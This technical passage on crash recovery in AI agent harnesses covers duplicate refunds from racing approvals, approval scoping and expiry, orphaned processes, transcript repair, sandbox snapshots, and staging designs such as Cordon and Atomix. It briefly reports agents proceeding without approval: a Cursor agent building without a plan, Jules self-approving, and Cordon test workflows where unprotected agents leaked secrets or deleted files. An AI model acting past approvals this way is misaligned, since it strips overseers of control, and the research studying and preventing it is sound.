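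Khan stored a paused run in a shared database and had between 2 and 16 processes send it the same approval, either all at once or spread over up to 25 milliseconds. Over 400 such runs, the approved action should have happened 400 times, but it happened 2,628 times out of a possible 2,640. When 16 processes started together, the action happened 16 times in every run, with both SQLite and PostgreSQL.

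No process reported an error. In a two-process version of the test, LangGraph's records afterwards showed only one branch, so the duplicate appeared only in Khan's separate ledger of effects.

The danger lasts about as long as the approved step takes to run. Khan had four processes share each approval, and varied the length of the step and the spread of the processes' arrival times. The table shows the average number of effects per approval, which should always be 1.

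| Time added to the approved step | All at once | Within 0.1 s | Within 0.5 s | Within 1 s | Within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

A refund request normally takes a second or two, so an employee who clicks again because nothing seems to be happening could well pay the customer twice.

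The cause is an old database problem called a lost update:

1. Process A reads the checkpoint and finds a question that nobody has answered.
2. Process B reads the same checkpoint and finds the same thing.
3. Both processes run the refund step.
4. Both record the answer as used.

LangGraph writes its record of the answer in the background while the approved step runs, so the record isn't guaranteed to be on disk until the step finishes. A process that reads the checkpoint before then may see the approval as unused. A more capable database doesn't prevent this, because each read and each write is valid on its own.

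The missing part is an atomic compare-and-swap, a single operation that changes the approval from "unused" to "used" only if it is still unused, and returns whether it succeeded. If two processes try at once, one succeeds and the other has to stop.

Khan's first attempt to add this check to LangGraph failed because it rejected the second process only when LangGraph wrote the answer, after that process had already produced its effect. The second attempt checks earlier, when a process reads the parked checkpoint. The process must first insert a row for that run and checkpoint into a table that allows only one such row. With this check, the effect happened once in each of the ten runs on each database. It also worked with the two processes on different machines, where unmodified LangGraph had produced the effect twice every time.

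The repair is off by default because LangGraph uses the same read operation to resume a paused run and to inspect it. With the repair on, a dashboard that lists pending refunds could use up every approval on the list by displaying it. This happened in Khan's own tests, and the package now lets a caller mark a read as an inspection.

### Changing an answer

An employee may approve an $80 refund and then notice that it should have been $75. According to LangGraph's documentation, resuming from an earlier checkpoint starts a new branch, so a developer might send the corrected answer to the checkpoint where the run paused. Khan tested this by sending "yes" and then "no" to the same checkpoint. The second run returned the result for "yes". LangGraph had stored the "no" but never used it, and the fault appeared in all five releases that Khan tested.

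Khan repeated the test with two Claude models running the agent. In all 80 runs, the agent followed the first answer again, and the approved tool ran a second time with the old value. A shop that tried to correct a refund this way could pay $80 twice.

The fault comes from reusing the answer already on record for a pause, a sensible rule that keeps repeated deliveries consistent. But Khan proves that no framework can handle both repeats and new branches correctly if the messages don't distinguish them. A second "yes" for the same pause may be an accidental repeat, which should do nothing, or a deliberate request for a second branch, which should run. Everything the framework can observe is the same in both cases, so any fixed response is wrong in one of them, and a random choice is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

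The message therefore needs a label. DBOS has a separate command for starting a branch and lets the sender attach an idempotency key to an answer. In Khan's tests, a new branch followed its own answer, and a repeated answer to a finished run had no effect.

A shop will rarely want two branches of one refund. It would probably do better to treat a changed answer as a withdrawal, which cancels the refund if the request hasn't gone out. Once the request may have gone out, a correction is a new action and needs its own approval.

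### What an approval should cover

If the harness stores "approved" as a simple flag on a run, the record doesn't show what the employee agreed to. European payment rules are stricter about a customer's own payments. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code.

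Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten agent runtimes handle approvals. For eight approval mechanisms, they could test whether the approved action stays fixed. Three kept it fixed, and a fourth did so unless somebody altered its storage directly. In the other four, whoever resumed the run, or other code in the run, could change the action after approval. OpenAI's toolkit rejected a resumed run whose arguments had changed, while LangGraph and Agno executed whatever arguments were in the saved state.

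The researchers were studying attacks, but a crash can cause the same mismatch by accident. If a new process asks the model again and gets a request for $95, an approval attached only to the run would also cover the new request. *Agent-First Tool API* avoids this by saving the complete call while the approval is pending and then executing the saved copy.

Even a fixed call can become wrong if circumstances change while it waits for approval. By the time a manager answers the stock-ordering agent in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, the supplier may have raised the price or run out of stock. While a refund waits over the weekend, a colleague might refund the customer by phone, or the customer might reverse the charge through the bank. The saved call would still have the right order and the right amount, $80, but the customer would already have been repaid.

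*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a runtime that ties each approval to the task's current state, the plan version, an expiry time and a single execution. In the paper's example, an application approves an invoice payment, and someone then blocks the vendor. The invoice and amount are the same, but the change in state invalidates the approval.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) applies a similar rule to coding agents. Its approvals cover the tool, its arguments and the actual file that a name refers to, so an approval no longer matches if someone replaces the file or points the name at a different one. An approval to commit code also covers the state of the repository. Each approval works only once and expires after ten minutes.

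A shop has to decide which changes should invalidate an approval. If an approval covered the whole order record, a new phone number would invalidate it, and employees would have to approve the same refund again. People who get many pointless requests may stop reading them. But if the approval covered only the customer and the amount, the harness would not detect the refund made by phone. For the $80 refund, the approval could reasonably cover the amount still refundable on the order, the status of the returned item, and the employee's permission to approve refunds.

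The ten-minute limit suits a programmer at a keyboard, but a refund request posted on Friday evening has to stay open until Monday. A shop can set one time limit for unanswered requests and a much shorter one for unused approvals, such as three days and 15 minutes. If the harness crashes after an approval and restarts five minutes later, it can pay the refund after checking that nothing relevant has changed. If it restarts the next morning, it has to request approval again.

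The check should come immediately before the payment, though something may still change between the two. *KedgeFlow* sorts such checks into three levels. At the strongest level, the outside service tests the condition in the same operation that makes the change. At the middle level, the system tests it just before sending the request, which leaves a short gap. At the weakest level, the system only observes the effect after the service has accepted the request. A payment service that refuses to refund more than the original charge provides the strongest level of check on the amount, but it can't check whether the employee who approved the refund still works for the company.

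### Approvals that stay spent

A harness must also decide whether an approval still counts after a crash interrupts its use. In *KedgeFlow*, each approved action comes with a single-use allowance. A gateway claims the allowance in a shared database before it contacts the outside service. It then obtains a credential for the service, checks the current policy, authorises the request and sends it. If the outcome is unknown, the allowance stays consumed.

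For the refund, the five crash intervals that the paper traces look like this:

| Where the crash falls | What the shared record shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| After the claim, before the gateway has a credential | Claimed, not sent | Whether the old process is still alive and may continue |
| After the gateway has a credential, before it authorises the request | Claimed, not sent | The same, and the old process may hold a working credential |
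| After authorisation, before contact with the payment service | Authorised | Whether the request went out |
| After contact, before a valid reply | Authorised | Whether the money moved |
| After the reply, before the gateway records it | Authorised | Whether the money moved, because the reply is lost |

The approval is used up in all five cases, although no money moves in the first two unless the old process keeps running. In those two cases, the rule requires an employee to approve the refund again, even though it probably never went out. This seems reasonable for a payment, because restoring the approval automatically would let both the old process and its replacement pay.

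The recovery rules also require the system to keep the identity of the interrupted attempt and to treat "not sent" and "no effect" as separate findings. The system can record the refund as paid only if it has authenticated evidence from the payment service. Anyone issuing a new approval or trying to offset the payment must first allow for the original request taking effect late.

Other designs follow the same principle. In *Agenra* (2026), a tool call that fails still uses up its one-time permit. Zhang and colleagues describe a runtime that claims an approval before the first step that can have an effect, and a crash after the claim leaves the approval spent.

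In tests of *KedgeFlow*, processes made 6,560 competing attempts to claim 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance. When 32 calls with the same permission reached the gateway at once, only one produced an effect. After a lost reply, the gateway refused a second call. These tests ran on one computer with a mock target and included no crashes. The system has no procedure yet for repairing a claim that a crash has left behind. A shop could therefore expect it to prevent a second refund, but a crash might leave a customer waiting until someone steps in.

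The rule is stricter than necessary while the refund's idempotency key is still valid. Resending the request with that key can't pay the customer twice, so the first approval arguably still covers it. The recovery code could be allowed only to resend the request with the same key.

#### Old checkpoints can revive an approval

A used approval has to stay used even if the rest of the run goes back to an earlier state. Suppose a harness saves a checkpoint at noon containing an unused approval, uses the approval to pay a customer at 12:01, and crashes later. If someone restores the noon checkpoint, the approval appears unused and the harness can pay again. Khan cites a paper on ACRFence, a defence against attacks that exploit this weakness. The paper calls the problem "authority resurrection".

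Kodathala and colleagues reproduced the problem in OpenAI's toolkit, LangGraph, Google's Agent Development Kit, Agno and Pydantic AI. In all five, an approval could be used only once within a run. But when the researchers rolled back the saved state and resumed, the action ran a second time, because the approvals had no unique number or expiry time. Approval features in CrewAI and AutoGen avoided the problem by asking again for every call.

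*KedgeFlow* has the same weak point in its shared database. Its proof that only one attempt can claim an allowance assumes that nobody restores an older copy of that database. Operators should therefore store the list of spent approvals separately from the checkpoints. Even then, restoring last night's backup could revive approvals that the harness has used since, so it would be prudent to cancel every approval granted before the restore.

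A stale copy of the approvals file can cause the same problem within seconds. A reviewer's program might read the file, then write the old version back after the agent has used one of the approvals. *Names Are Not Objects* prevents this by requiring a program to hold a lock from before it reads the file until after it has written the change.

Expiry times limit the damage if these precautions fail. If an approval expires 15 minutes after the employee gives it, an agent restored from yesterday's backup can't use it. Stored credentials need similar limits because a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant that access to end (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, *Always-On Agents*, 2026).

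### When nobody answers

If an approval request gets no answer, the harness can wait indefinitely, count the silence as "no", or count it as "yes". OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that can run commands on its user's computer, treats a request that times out as denied. Its *exec approvals* also deny a command by default when the agent can't ask anyone.

One setting can reverse the first of these defaults. The OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Exec Approvals*, a third-party guide, lists a fallback called "full", which allows every command when no approval screen is reachable. With that setting, if the program that displays the requests crashed, commands would run without approval, which makes the arrangement fail-deadly.

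Jules, Google's coding agent, shows the user a plan before it writes any code. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, it eventually approves the plan itself if the user navigates away. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, reports that Codex has a related option for questions the agent asks while planning. An optional field lets the program hosting the agent resolve an unanswered question after a set time. These defaults may be reasonable for a coding plan, since a user can usually discard bad code, but they would be a poor choice for a refund, which the shop may not be able to recover.

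Counting silence as "no" can also be the less cautious choice. In *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes an agent that asked to switch to a mode in which it plans before acting. The user ignored the question, which disappeared after a while, and the agent built the feature without a plan. Here "no" removed a safeguard, because the agent was asking permission to be more careful. A developer has to choose the default for each question by comparing what the agent will do after each answer.

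The harness should also record an expired request as a timeout, not a rejection. In *Switch Timer is useless*, another Cursor user complains that the editor reported an expired request as a user rejection, and so blocked work the user had already agreed to. These are individual complaints, but in the refund run the same mislabelling could lead the model to email the customer that the shop has refused the refund, when the only employee who could approve it was at lunch. An expired request should go to another employee instead.

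If an approval request's timer exists only in memory, every restart resets it, and a request in a harness that crashes often may never expire. Saving the deadline as a date and time fixes this, but the deadline can then pass while the harness is down. A harness that treats silence as refusal can ask again when it restarts, but one that treats silence as approval might restart on Monday, find that the deadline passed on Saturday, and pay a refund that nobody had a chance to refuse. If a shop lets requests be approved by timeout at all, it should pause the timer whenever employees have no way to answer.

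## Files, transcripts and child processes left behind

An approval stored in a database is still there after the harness crashes or is killed. But the machine where the harness ran is usually left with commands still running, stale locks, half-written files and a transcript that may stop in the middle of a tool call. These leftovers cause the most problems for coding agents, but they also affect the refund agent if it works through scripts.

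### Orphaned processes

Suppose the agent issues refunds by running a script that contacts the payment service. While the script waits to connect, the machine runs short of memory and the kernel kills the harness. The kernel frees the harness's memory and closes its files and connections, but leaves the script running under a new parent, usually the system's first process. A replacement harness finds an intent without a result, queries the payment service and finds no refund. If it issues the refund now, the orphaned script may still connect and issue a second one, unless both requests carry the same idempotency key.

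The orphaned script is much like a request still in flight, except that the new harness can kill it. Killing it prevents further requests, but one already sent may still take effect, so the harness should kill the script first and then query the payment service.

Some orphaned child processes end without intervention. If a child sends its output to the harness through a pipe, its next write after the harness dies normally triggers a signal that ends it. A script that prints nothing until it has finished will therefore do all its work before the signal can stop it.

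Claude Code has also left orphaned processes behind. Its release notes, reposted in *Compare Versions*, mention helper processes that kept running at 100 percent CPU on macOS after their parent background service had exited. But a surviving process isn't always a fault. According to a February 2026 note in *Commit graph*, a copy of Codex's change history, Codex deliberately keeps background terminals open at the end of a turn so that a web server the agent has started is still available in the next one. Its non-interactive mode kills them all. A harness therefore has to record which processes should outlive a turn, or the next instance of the harness has no way to distinguish a useful server from a stray script.

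Operating systems offer several ways to stop a harness's children along with it:

| Method | How it works | If SIGKILL ends the harness | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process group | One signal reaches every process in the group | Another process has to send the signal | A child that starts its own group |
| Parent-death signal (Linux) | The kernel signals a child when its parent dies | It works | Grandchildren, which don't inherit the setting |
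| Control group (Linux) | The kernel kills every member on request | A supervisor outside the group has to make the request | Work that the agent handed to another service |
| Container with the harness as its first process | The kernel kills everything inside when the first process dies | It works | Work that the agent handed to another service |

A new harness can signal an old process group if the journal records the group's number, but the system reuses these numbers, so the journal should also record when the process started. Linux sends the parent-death signal when the thread that started the child ends, even if the rest of the harness is still running, so a harness that launches commands from short-lived threads could kill its own commands. Control groups are harder to escape, and systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, by default kills whatever remains in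 a service's control group when the service stops.

A container protects against orphaned processes only if the harness runs inside it. Many harnesses run outside the container and send commands into it, so the container and everything in it keep running after the harness dies. Killing everything together can also do harm, for example by interrupting a database migration halfway through.

SIGKILL doesn't always take effect promptly, because a process can be stuck in an operation inside the kernel. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a run in which an agent was trying to start a virtual machine with QEMU. An earlier QEMU process kept the network port in use despite repeated kill commands, which delayed the agent by about three minutes.

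### Stale locks

Harnesses use locks to stop two processes from working on the same session or folder. If a harness takes a lock with a kernel call such as flock, the kernel releases it once no process has the locked file open. A child that inherited the open file can therefore keep the lock after the harness dies.

A lock file is an ordinary file whose existence means "in use", and it stays on disk after a crash. Git creates index.lock while it updates its list of files. If a crash leaves index.lock behind, later Git commands that change the list fail until someone deletes the lock file.

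Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had trouble with leftover session locks in October 2026. According to Kimi's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.3.0 began to warn users who sent a message to a session that was already open elsewhere, and let them retry or cancel. Two days later, version 2.3.1 added an offer to take over a session that an exited process had left locked. It also fixed a bug that sometimes kept sessions occupied after a crash on macOS and Linux, and added a switch to turn the lock off.

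A lock file is easier to clear safely if it records the owner's process ID, start time and machine. A new harness on the same machine can then check whether that process still exists. If the owner was on another machine, the harness can't check this way, so a lease that expires is more useful. An orphaned test run may still be writing to the folder after the owner has died, so the new harness should stop the old one's child processes before it takes the lock.

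### Files that survive a crash

Programs often collect output in memory and pass it to the kernel in batches. SIGKILL destroys whatever the harness has not yet passed to the kernel. Data that has reached the kernel survives SIGKILL, but a power cut can destroy it unless the program has synced it to disk. A harness can therefore pass every SIGKILL test and still lose part of its journal when the machine loses power.

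Two current harnesses lost records even on SIGTERM, which leaves time to save them. Kimi Code's non-interactive mode lost session records when an error or a termination signal ended the run, until version 0.41.0 fixed this in September 2026. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* list a similar fix for Claude Code, whose transcript lacked the result of a running command when SIGTERM stopped a non-interactive run. Scripts and servers use these modes, and servers routinely send SIGTERM.

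A full disk can do the same damage without a crash. Before version 2.1.108 (April 2026), Claude Code silently ignored failures to write its transcript, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). That version logs them, but a harness that issues refunds should also withhold the payment when it can't write the transcript.

Overwriting a file in place is risky because a crash partway through leaves a mixture of old and new, or an empty file. The usual remedy has four steps:

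1. Write the new version to a temporary file in the same folder.
2. Sync the temporary file to the disk.
3. Rename it over the old file.
4. Sync the folder, so that the rename survives a power cut.

The rename happens in full or not at all, so another program finds either the old version or the new one. Without the sync in step 2, a power cut on some file systems can leave an empty file under the new name. A crash before step 3 leaves only a stray temporary file. Journals don't need the rename, because the harness only appends to them and can sync after each entry.

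This method protects only one file at a time. If an agent is renaming a function in ten files and the harness stops after six, each file is intact, but the program doesn't work because four files still use the old name. Some coding agents limit the damage by working in a separate copy of the project, which Git calls a worktree, but these copies pile up. Anthropic changed Claude Code's clean-up in April 2026 because it had been keeping certain worktrees indefinitely after their changes were merged into the main project. Deleting worktrees too soon would be worse, because one left by a crash may hold the only copy of unfinished work.

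### A tool request with no result

A crash during a tool call can leave a transcript that the model's interface won't accept. Some interfaces require a result after every tool request. If the harness saved the request but died before saving a result, the resumed conversation breaks this rule, and the interface returns an error before the model reads anything.

LifeJiggy (2026) reported this in Moonshot AI's agent code after a session ran out of memory or was forcibly killed during a tool call. The harness also held back every new message from the user. The same mismatch between tool calls and results corrupts sessions in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and makes them unrecoverable, according to *fix(session): fix root causes and reconstruction of tool_use/tool_result mismatch* (altendky, 2026), which links eight related reports. Claude Code could not resume some older sessions for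 this reason until a fix listed in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.86*.

The harness has to repair the transcript before it can continue, and the repair determines what the model believes about the refund:

| Repair | What the model reads | Its likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the request | Staff approved the refund, and nothing has happened since | Request the refund |
| Insert a false failure | The refund failed | Try again |
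| Insert "interrupted, outcome unknown" | The refund may have gone through | Check with the payment service |

Dropping the request is probably the most misleading repair after a crash during a call, because it removes the only sign that the money may have moved. A false failure shows the model that a call was attempted, but it can prompt a retry. Li's LIMBO results suggest that the wording matters. Frontier models caused far more duplicates after a misleading server error, which resembles a false failure, than after a timeout, which resembles an unknown outcome.

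LifeJiggy's proposed repair, *fix(agent-core): handle incomplete tool_calls on session resume*, takes the first approach and strips unanswered requests from the end of the conversation before sending it to the model. This gets the session working again and is harmless if the interrupted request was a file search. If it was the $80 refund, the repair could lead to a second payment, unless the harness kept a separate journal and blocked the repeat.

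Dropping the request is accurate only if the model's reply broke off before the harness began to act on it, because then no call ran. OpenClaw's repair code used to skip such replies to avoid inventing results for them. This left the unanswered requests in place, and Anthropic's API rejected every later message until a person reset the session. *fix(repair): strip tool_use blocks from error/aborted messages instead of skipping* removes the requests and keeps the text. A harness should do this only if its journal shows no sign that the call had started, and otherwise use the "outcome unknown" message.

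A tool call may have finished even if its result is missing. In *`tool_call:completed` event lost after connection reconnect in `stream-json` mode*, weiji reported that Cursor's command-line agent never output a completion event for a tool call if the connection dropped while the call was running. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. A program monitoring the agent's output would have counted the finished call as still running.

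### Snapshots of the whole sandbox

An agent may be unable to resume even with a valid transcript and intact files. Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, where they install packages and start servers that later commands depend on. Wu, Chang and colleagues took 50 tasks that an agent had completed without a crash from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They then crashed each task once at a random point and let a live model continue. Agents completed 28 percent of the tasks when only their conversation was restored, and 34 percent when their files were restored too. Starting again from scratch always worked but took a median of 1.55 times as long as a run without a crash.

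Saving the whole sandbox after every turn also works, but it's slow when many sandboxes share a disk, mainly because the memory of running processes has to be saved too. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, it made Claude Code's tasks take up to 3.78 times as long.

The researchers' system, Crab, saves only what has changed. It sits between the agent and the model and watches for the agent's next request to the model, which shows that the previous tool calls have finished. A monitor in the kernel reports which files and processes have changed since the last snapshot. Crab saves those while the model works on its reply, and holds the reply back until the snapshot is complete. It ignores most temporary files and short-lived processes, so up to 87 percent of turns needed no snapshot. In 2,063 hand-labelled turns, the monitor missed no change that mattered.

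Crab was tested by crashing 100 tasks for each of three agents. Every run that Crab restored succeeded, and typical completion times stayed within 1.9 percent of those without crashes or snapshots. On Terminal-Bench, 8 to 13 percent of runs succeeded when only the conversation was restored, and 28 to 42 percent when the files were restored too. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs and rarely leave anything running, every run succeeded when the conversation and files were restored. The runs replayed recorded model replies. The crashes hit the sandboxes, so the results don't cover a crash of Crab itself.

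*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes snapshots much faster for agents that try one approach, go back and try another. It freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top to receive later changes. At the same time, it makes a frozen copy of the agent's process, which shares memory with the original until either one changes it. To go back, it switches the layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. Files and memory have to be restored together, because otherwise a running program's memory would refer to files that no longer exist.

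DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to make a snapshot, which it does while the agent waits for the model, and 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore one. In the same tests, E2B, a widely used sandbox, took about 1,070 milliseconds to make a snapshot and about 425 to restore one. DeltaBox is this fast at restoring only when the frozen copy is still in memory, and that copy is lost if the machine crashes. To allow recovery from crashes, DeltaBox also writes each process to disk in the background. Restoring from disk took 9.29 milliseconds on a machine that was still running. If the machine fails before the background write finishes, DeltaBox would presumably have to restore an earlier snapshot.

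A simpler design copies the agent's folder before each risky command. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a prototype that restores the copy if the command reports an error and discards it if the command succeeds. The prototype reversed all 20 failures in Yan's test. With a folder of about 250 megabytes, installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5 percent, but the increase between these two times is about 39 percent.

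Yan's method works better when a command fails than when the harness dies. The harness has to detect the error and restore the folder from the copy, so if it dies while the command is running, the folder stays half-changed. To restore it, a new process would need a durable record showing that a command had started and where the copy is.

Snapshots can also be less frequent. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit for testing models, can save a checkpoint every three turns, for example, and restores the latest one when someone retries the test. A crash just before the next checkpoint means repeating almost three turns.

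### Old files and a new deployment

These snapshots don't cover anything outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent is changing the shop's checkout page, and the runtime takes a snapshot when the folder holds version 11. The agent then writes version 12 and deploys it to the live website, but the sandbox crashes during a last round of tests. The runtime restores version 11 and the conversation that went with it. Customers are now using version 12, but the agent's files and memory contain no record of it.

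The agent may write and deploy version 12 again, which mostly wastes time. It does more harm if someone first asks it for a small correction, because it then corrects version 11 and deploys the result, unintentionally removing version 12 from the website. If version 12 had also changed the layout of the order database, the older code might fail on every order.

An ordinary error can cause the same mismatch under Yan's method. A deployment script may put the new version online and then report an error because a final check timed out. The prototype would then restore the old files while the new version stayed online.

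Crab adds a risk when the agent runs outside the sandbox. It logs each command before passing it on, and if the sandbox crashes before the command finishes, Crab restores the last snapshot and sends the command again. This is correct for a command that only edits files, because the restored sandbox contains none of the command's partial changes. But if the command was the refund script, the customer may be refunded twice, for a total of $160, while the agent sees only one successful call. The DeltaBox paper states this limit more explicitly. It lets DeltaBox reissue model requests and downloads, but says that changes to a remote database need help from outside the sandbox.

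The harness can at least keep its record of external effects out of the snapshot. In Agent libOS, Zhang's runtime, restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's earlier state but keeps later records of external effects, model calls and human decisions. A harness with such records can compare them with the time of the snapshot and report to the model that version 12 went live afterwards, so the agent's files are out of date. Version 12 is still online, though, and going back to version 11 would take another deployment.

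## Staging, committing and compensating external effects

Putting version 11 of the shop's checkout page back online would be a compensation, which offsets an earlier effect without erasing it. The harness could instead have staged version 12, holding back its deployment until every test had passed. Both techniques are older than language models, and both change the state the system is in after a crash.

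### Two-phase commit, sagas and outboxes

Suppose the shop wants the payment service and its order database to change together or not at all. In two-phase commit, a coordinator (here the harness) first asks each participant to prepare. A participant that can do its part saves whatever it needs to finish or cancel later, then replies that it is prepared. Once all participants have replied, the coordinator records its decision to commit and tells them. If a reply doesn't come soon enough, the coordinator tells the other participants to abort. The protocol was still little known when *Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) listed only one earlier public mention of it.

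The weak point is the coordinator. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* explains that if the coordinator dies after every participant has prepared, none of them can determine whether it decided to commit or abort, so they have to wait until someone repairs it. Appointing a replacement isn't enough, because the old coordinator may resume, for example when a laptop wakes from sleep, and participants may then receive messages from two processes that are both acting as coordinator. Preventing this is as hard as the original problem. A harness that can die at any moment is a poor coordinator, and ordinary web services and mail servers have no prepare step for it to use.

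*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) avoids the long wait by giving up the single commit. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, which commit one at a time and have compensating transactions *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁. Either every transaction commits, or the system compensates for the ones that already have. While the saga runs, other programs can see and act on its intermediate results. If the refund agent pays the customer and then permanently fails to update the order, *C*₁ has to take the $80 back.

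An outbox solves a narrower problem, in which the harness marks the order as refunded and crashes before emailing the customer. The harness writes the email to a table in the order database, in the same transaction as the order update, so a crash saves either both or neither. A separate program then sends the emails in the table. That program can still crash between sending an email and marking it as sent, so the customer may get two copies. *Queues Are Databases* (Gray, 1995) argued for building message queues into database systems, partly because queues need the recovery features that databases already have.

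### Checking the whole task before releasing anything

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that extends the outbox to everything an agent does in a task. If a tool changes a local file, Cordon makes the change in a separate copy that only this task can see. If a tool would contact the outside world, Cordon puts the request in an outbox along with its destination, contents, the earlier results it draws on, the authority for it and an idempotency key. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task and either releases everything or discards it.

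This catches problems that aren't visible in any single call. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but together they may leak the key.

For the refund, the payment, the order update and the email all wait in the outbox. Before committing, Cordon writes a manifest that lists the staged files, the deletions and the waiting requests. Recovery after a crash depends on how far the task had got:

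| State when Cordon dies | What recovery does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record of any execution | Aborts the task |
| Executing, with some steps recorded | Asks a person to review it |
| Checking the task | Runs the check again |
| Manifest written, commit unfinished | Finishes the local changes if the files match the manifest, and otherwise rolls them back |
| Committed, with a request still waiting | Keeps the request waiting |
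| Request sent, with no result recorded | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed to complete |

In the first four cases the customer has received neither money nor an email. In the last case the outcome is unknown. Staging confines this uncertainty to the final few seconds, when Cordon releases the requests, but doesn't remove it.

Chen and colleagues mostly tested whether Cordon blocks harmful actions. They built 45 workflows that each led an agent to break a policy, for example by sending out a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Strategies based on existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon raised the average task time, including the wait for approval, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every request.

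A separate test compared ways of undoing a bad step in 15 trials. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could never continue, because Git's restore command ignores files it doesn't track. These trials rolled back a step on request, which is easier than recovering after Cordon crashes or is killed halfway through a commit. Cordon also can't stage effects it can't observe, such as a plugin's hidden side effects.

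### Waiting for earlier work on the same order

Staging a task's effects doesn't protect it from other tasks. Suppose a customer phones about a refund while the returned parcel is being processed, and two agents take up the same order. Each may find that the refund hasn't been paid and stage a payment of $80.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, address this by deciding when an effect may become final. Atomix gives each transaction a number, its epoch, and records every resource the transaction reads or may change. The harness then seals the transaction, after which it can't add anything. For each resource *r*, the harness also maintains a frontier, which it advances to *e* only when every transaction on *r* with an epoch below *e* has finished. A sealed transaction *T* with epoch *e*(*T*) may commit only if

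frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or may change.

Let the phone agent have epoch 5 and the parcel agent epoch 7, and suppose both read version 3 of the order:

1. The parcel agent finishes first and seals its transaction. The order's frontier is at 5, so its payment has to wait.
2. The phone agent's transaction commits. The customer gets $80, and the order moves to version 4.
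3. The harness advances the frontier to 7, which lets Atomix consider the parcel agent's transaction.
4. Atomix sees that this transaction relied on version 3, discards the waiting payment and lets the agent try again.
5. The agent reads the order, finds the refund and pays nothing.

If the phone agent dies before step 2, the parcel agent waits until the harness declares the phone agent's transaction over. Other orders continue because they have their own frontiers. But if the phone agent was only frozen, declaring its transaction over too soon brings back the risk of a double payment. In a test where the harness was set to advance the frontier too early, transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials.

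#### What Atomix holds back

What Atomix does with a call depends on the label that a developer gives the tool:

- **Reversible** calls run at once, and Atomix compensates for them if the transaction aborts.
- **Bufferable** calls, such as writes to local files, wait until the commit.
- **Irreversible** calls, such as emails and transfers, also wait, and the agent receives an acknowledgment that the call is queued.

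If a developer labels the refund payment as irreversible and the order update as reversible, the order is marked as refunded while the payment is still waiting. If the harness crashes at that point, the customer is left unpaid but the case looks closed. Labelling the order update as bufferable avoids this.

Atomix logs each pending effect before it runs and marks it as committed afterwards. In unit tests, Mohammadi and colleagues interrupted a call at four points, 50 times each. The effect never happened in the 100 trials interrupted before it ran, and happened exactly once in the other 100. The tests used one process and a local SQLite database. The researchers do not claim exactly-once effects across crashes in general, so a remote payment still needs an idempotency key or a status query.

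In a larger test, GPT-4.1 handled simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer while 30 percent of tool calls failed in some way. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray effects. It completed 16 when replaying from checkpoints, and at most two with each of six other methods. Even without faults, the agent completed only six of ten tasks.

Atomix differed more clearly from checkpoint replay on 500 emails that should not have been sent because the task had aborted. Atomix sent none of them, checkpoint replay sent 200, and a saga sent 400 because compensation can't unsend an email. Two other methods also sent none, but needed more code for each tool. When the researchers mislabelled the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500, so its protection depends on developers labelling every tool correctly.

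### Committing one cycle of work at a time

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea to data analysis. The agent works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. It commits a cycle's changes to an append-only workspace only if validation succeeds. Otherwise it discards them, removes the failed attempt from its memory and retries up to twice. Validation consists of a check for errors, a review by a model, and an estimate by a second, small model of how far the evidence supports each decision.

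A crash before validation should lose only one cycle of work. A crash during a commit should leave earlier workspace entries intact, and a crash after the commit should also preserve the new entries and a trace for recovery. Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the analysis but did not test crashes or external effects. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, their agent scored 74.6 percent, compared with 64.0 for Claude Code using the same model. Letting failed attempts into the workspace and memory lowered the score on one group of tasks from 90.0 to 78.3.

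Forgetting failed attempts helps an analyst but could lead the refund agent to pay a customer twice. If a cycle issued the refund and then failed validation, the next attempt would have no record of the payment. The paper proposes ready-made skills with idempotency keys, action logs and automatic compensation for such work. Without them, a refund needs a record of external effects that survives a failed cycle.

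### Reversing steps that have already happened

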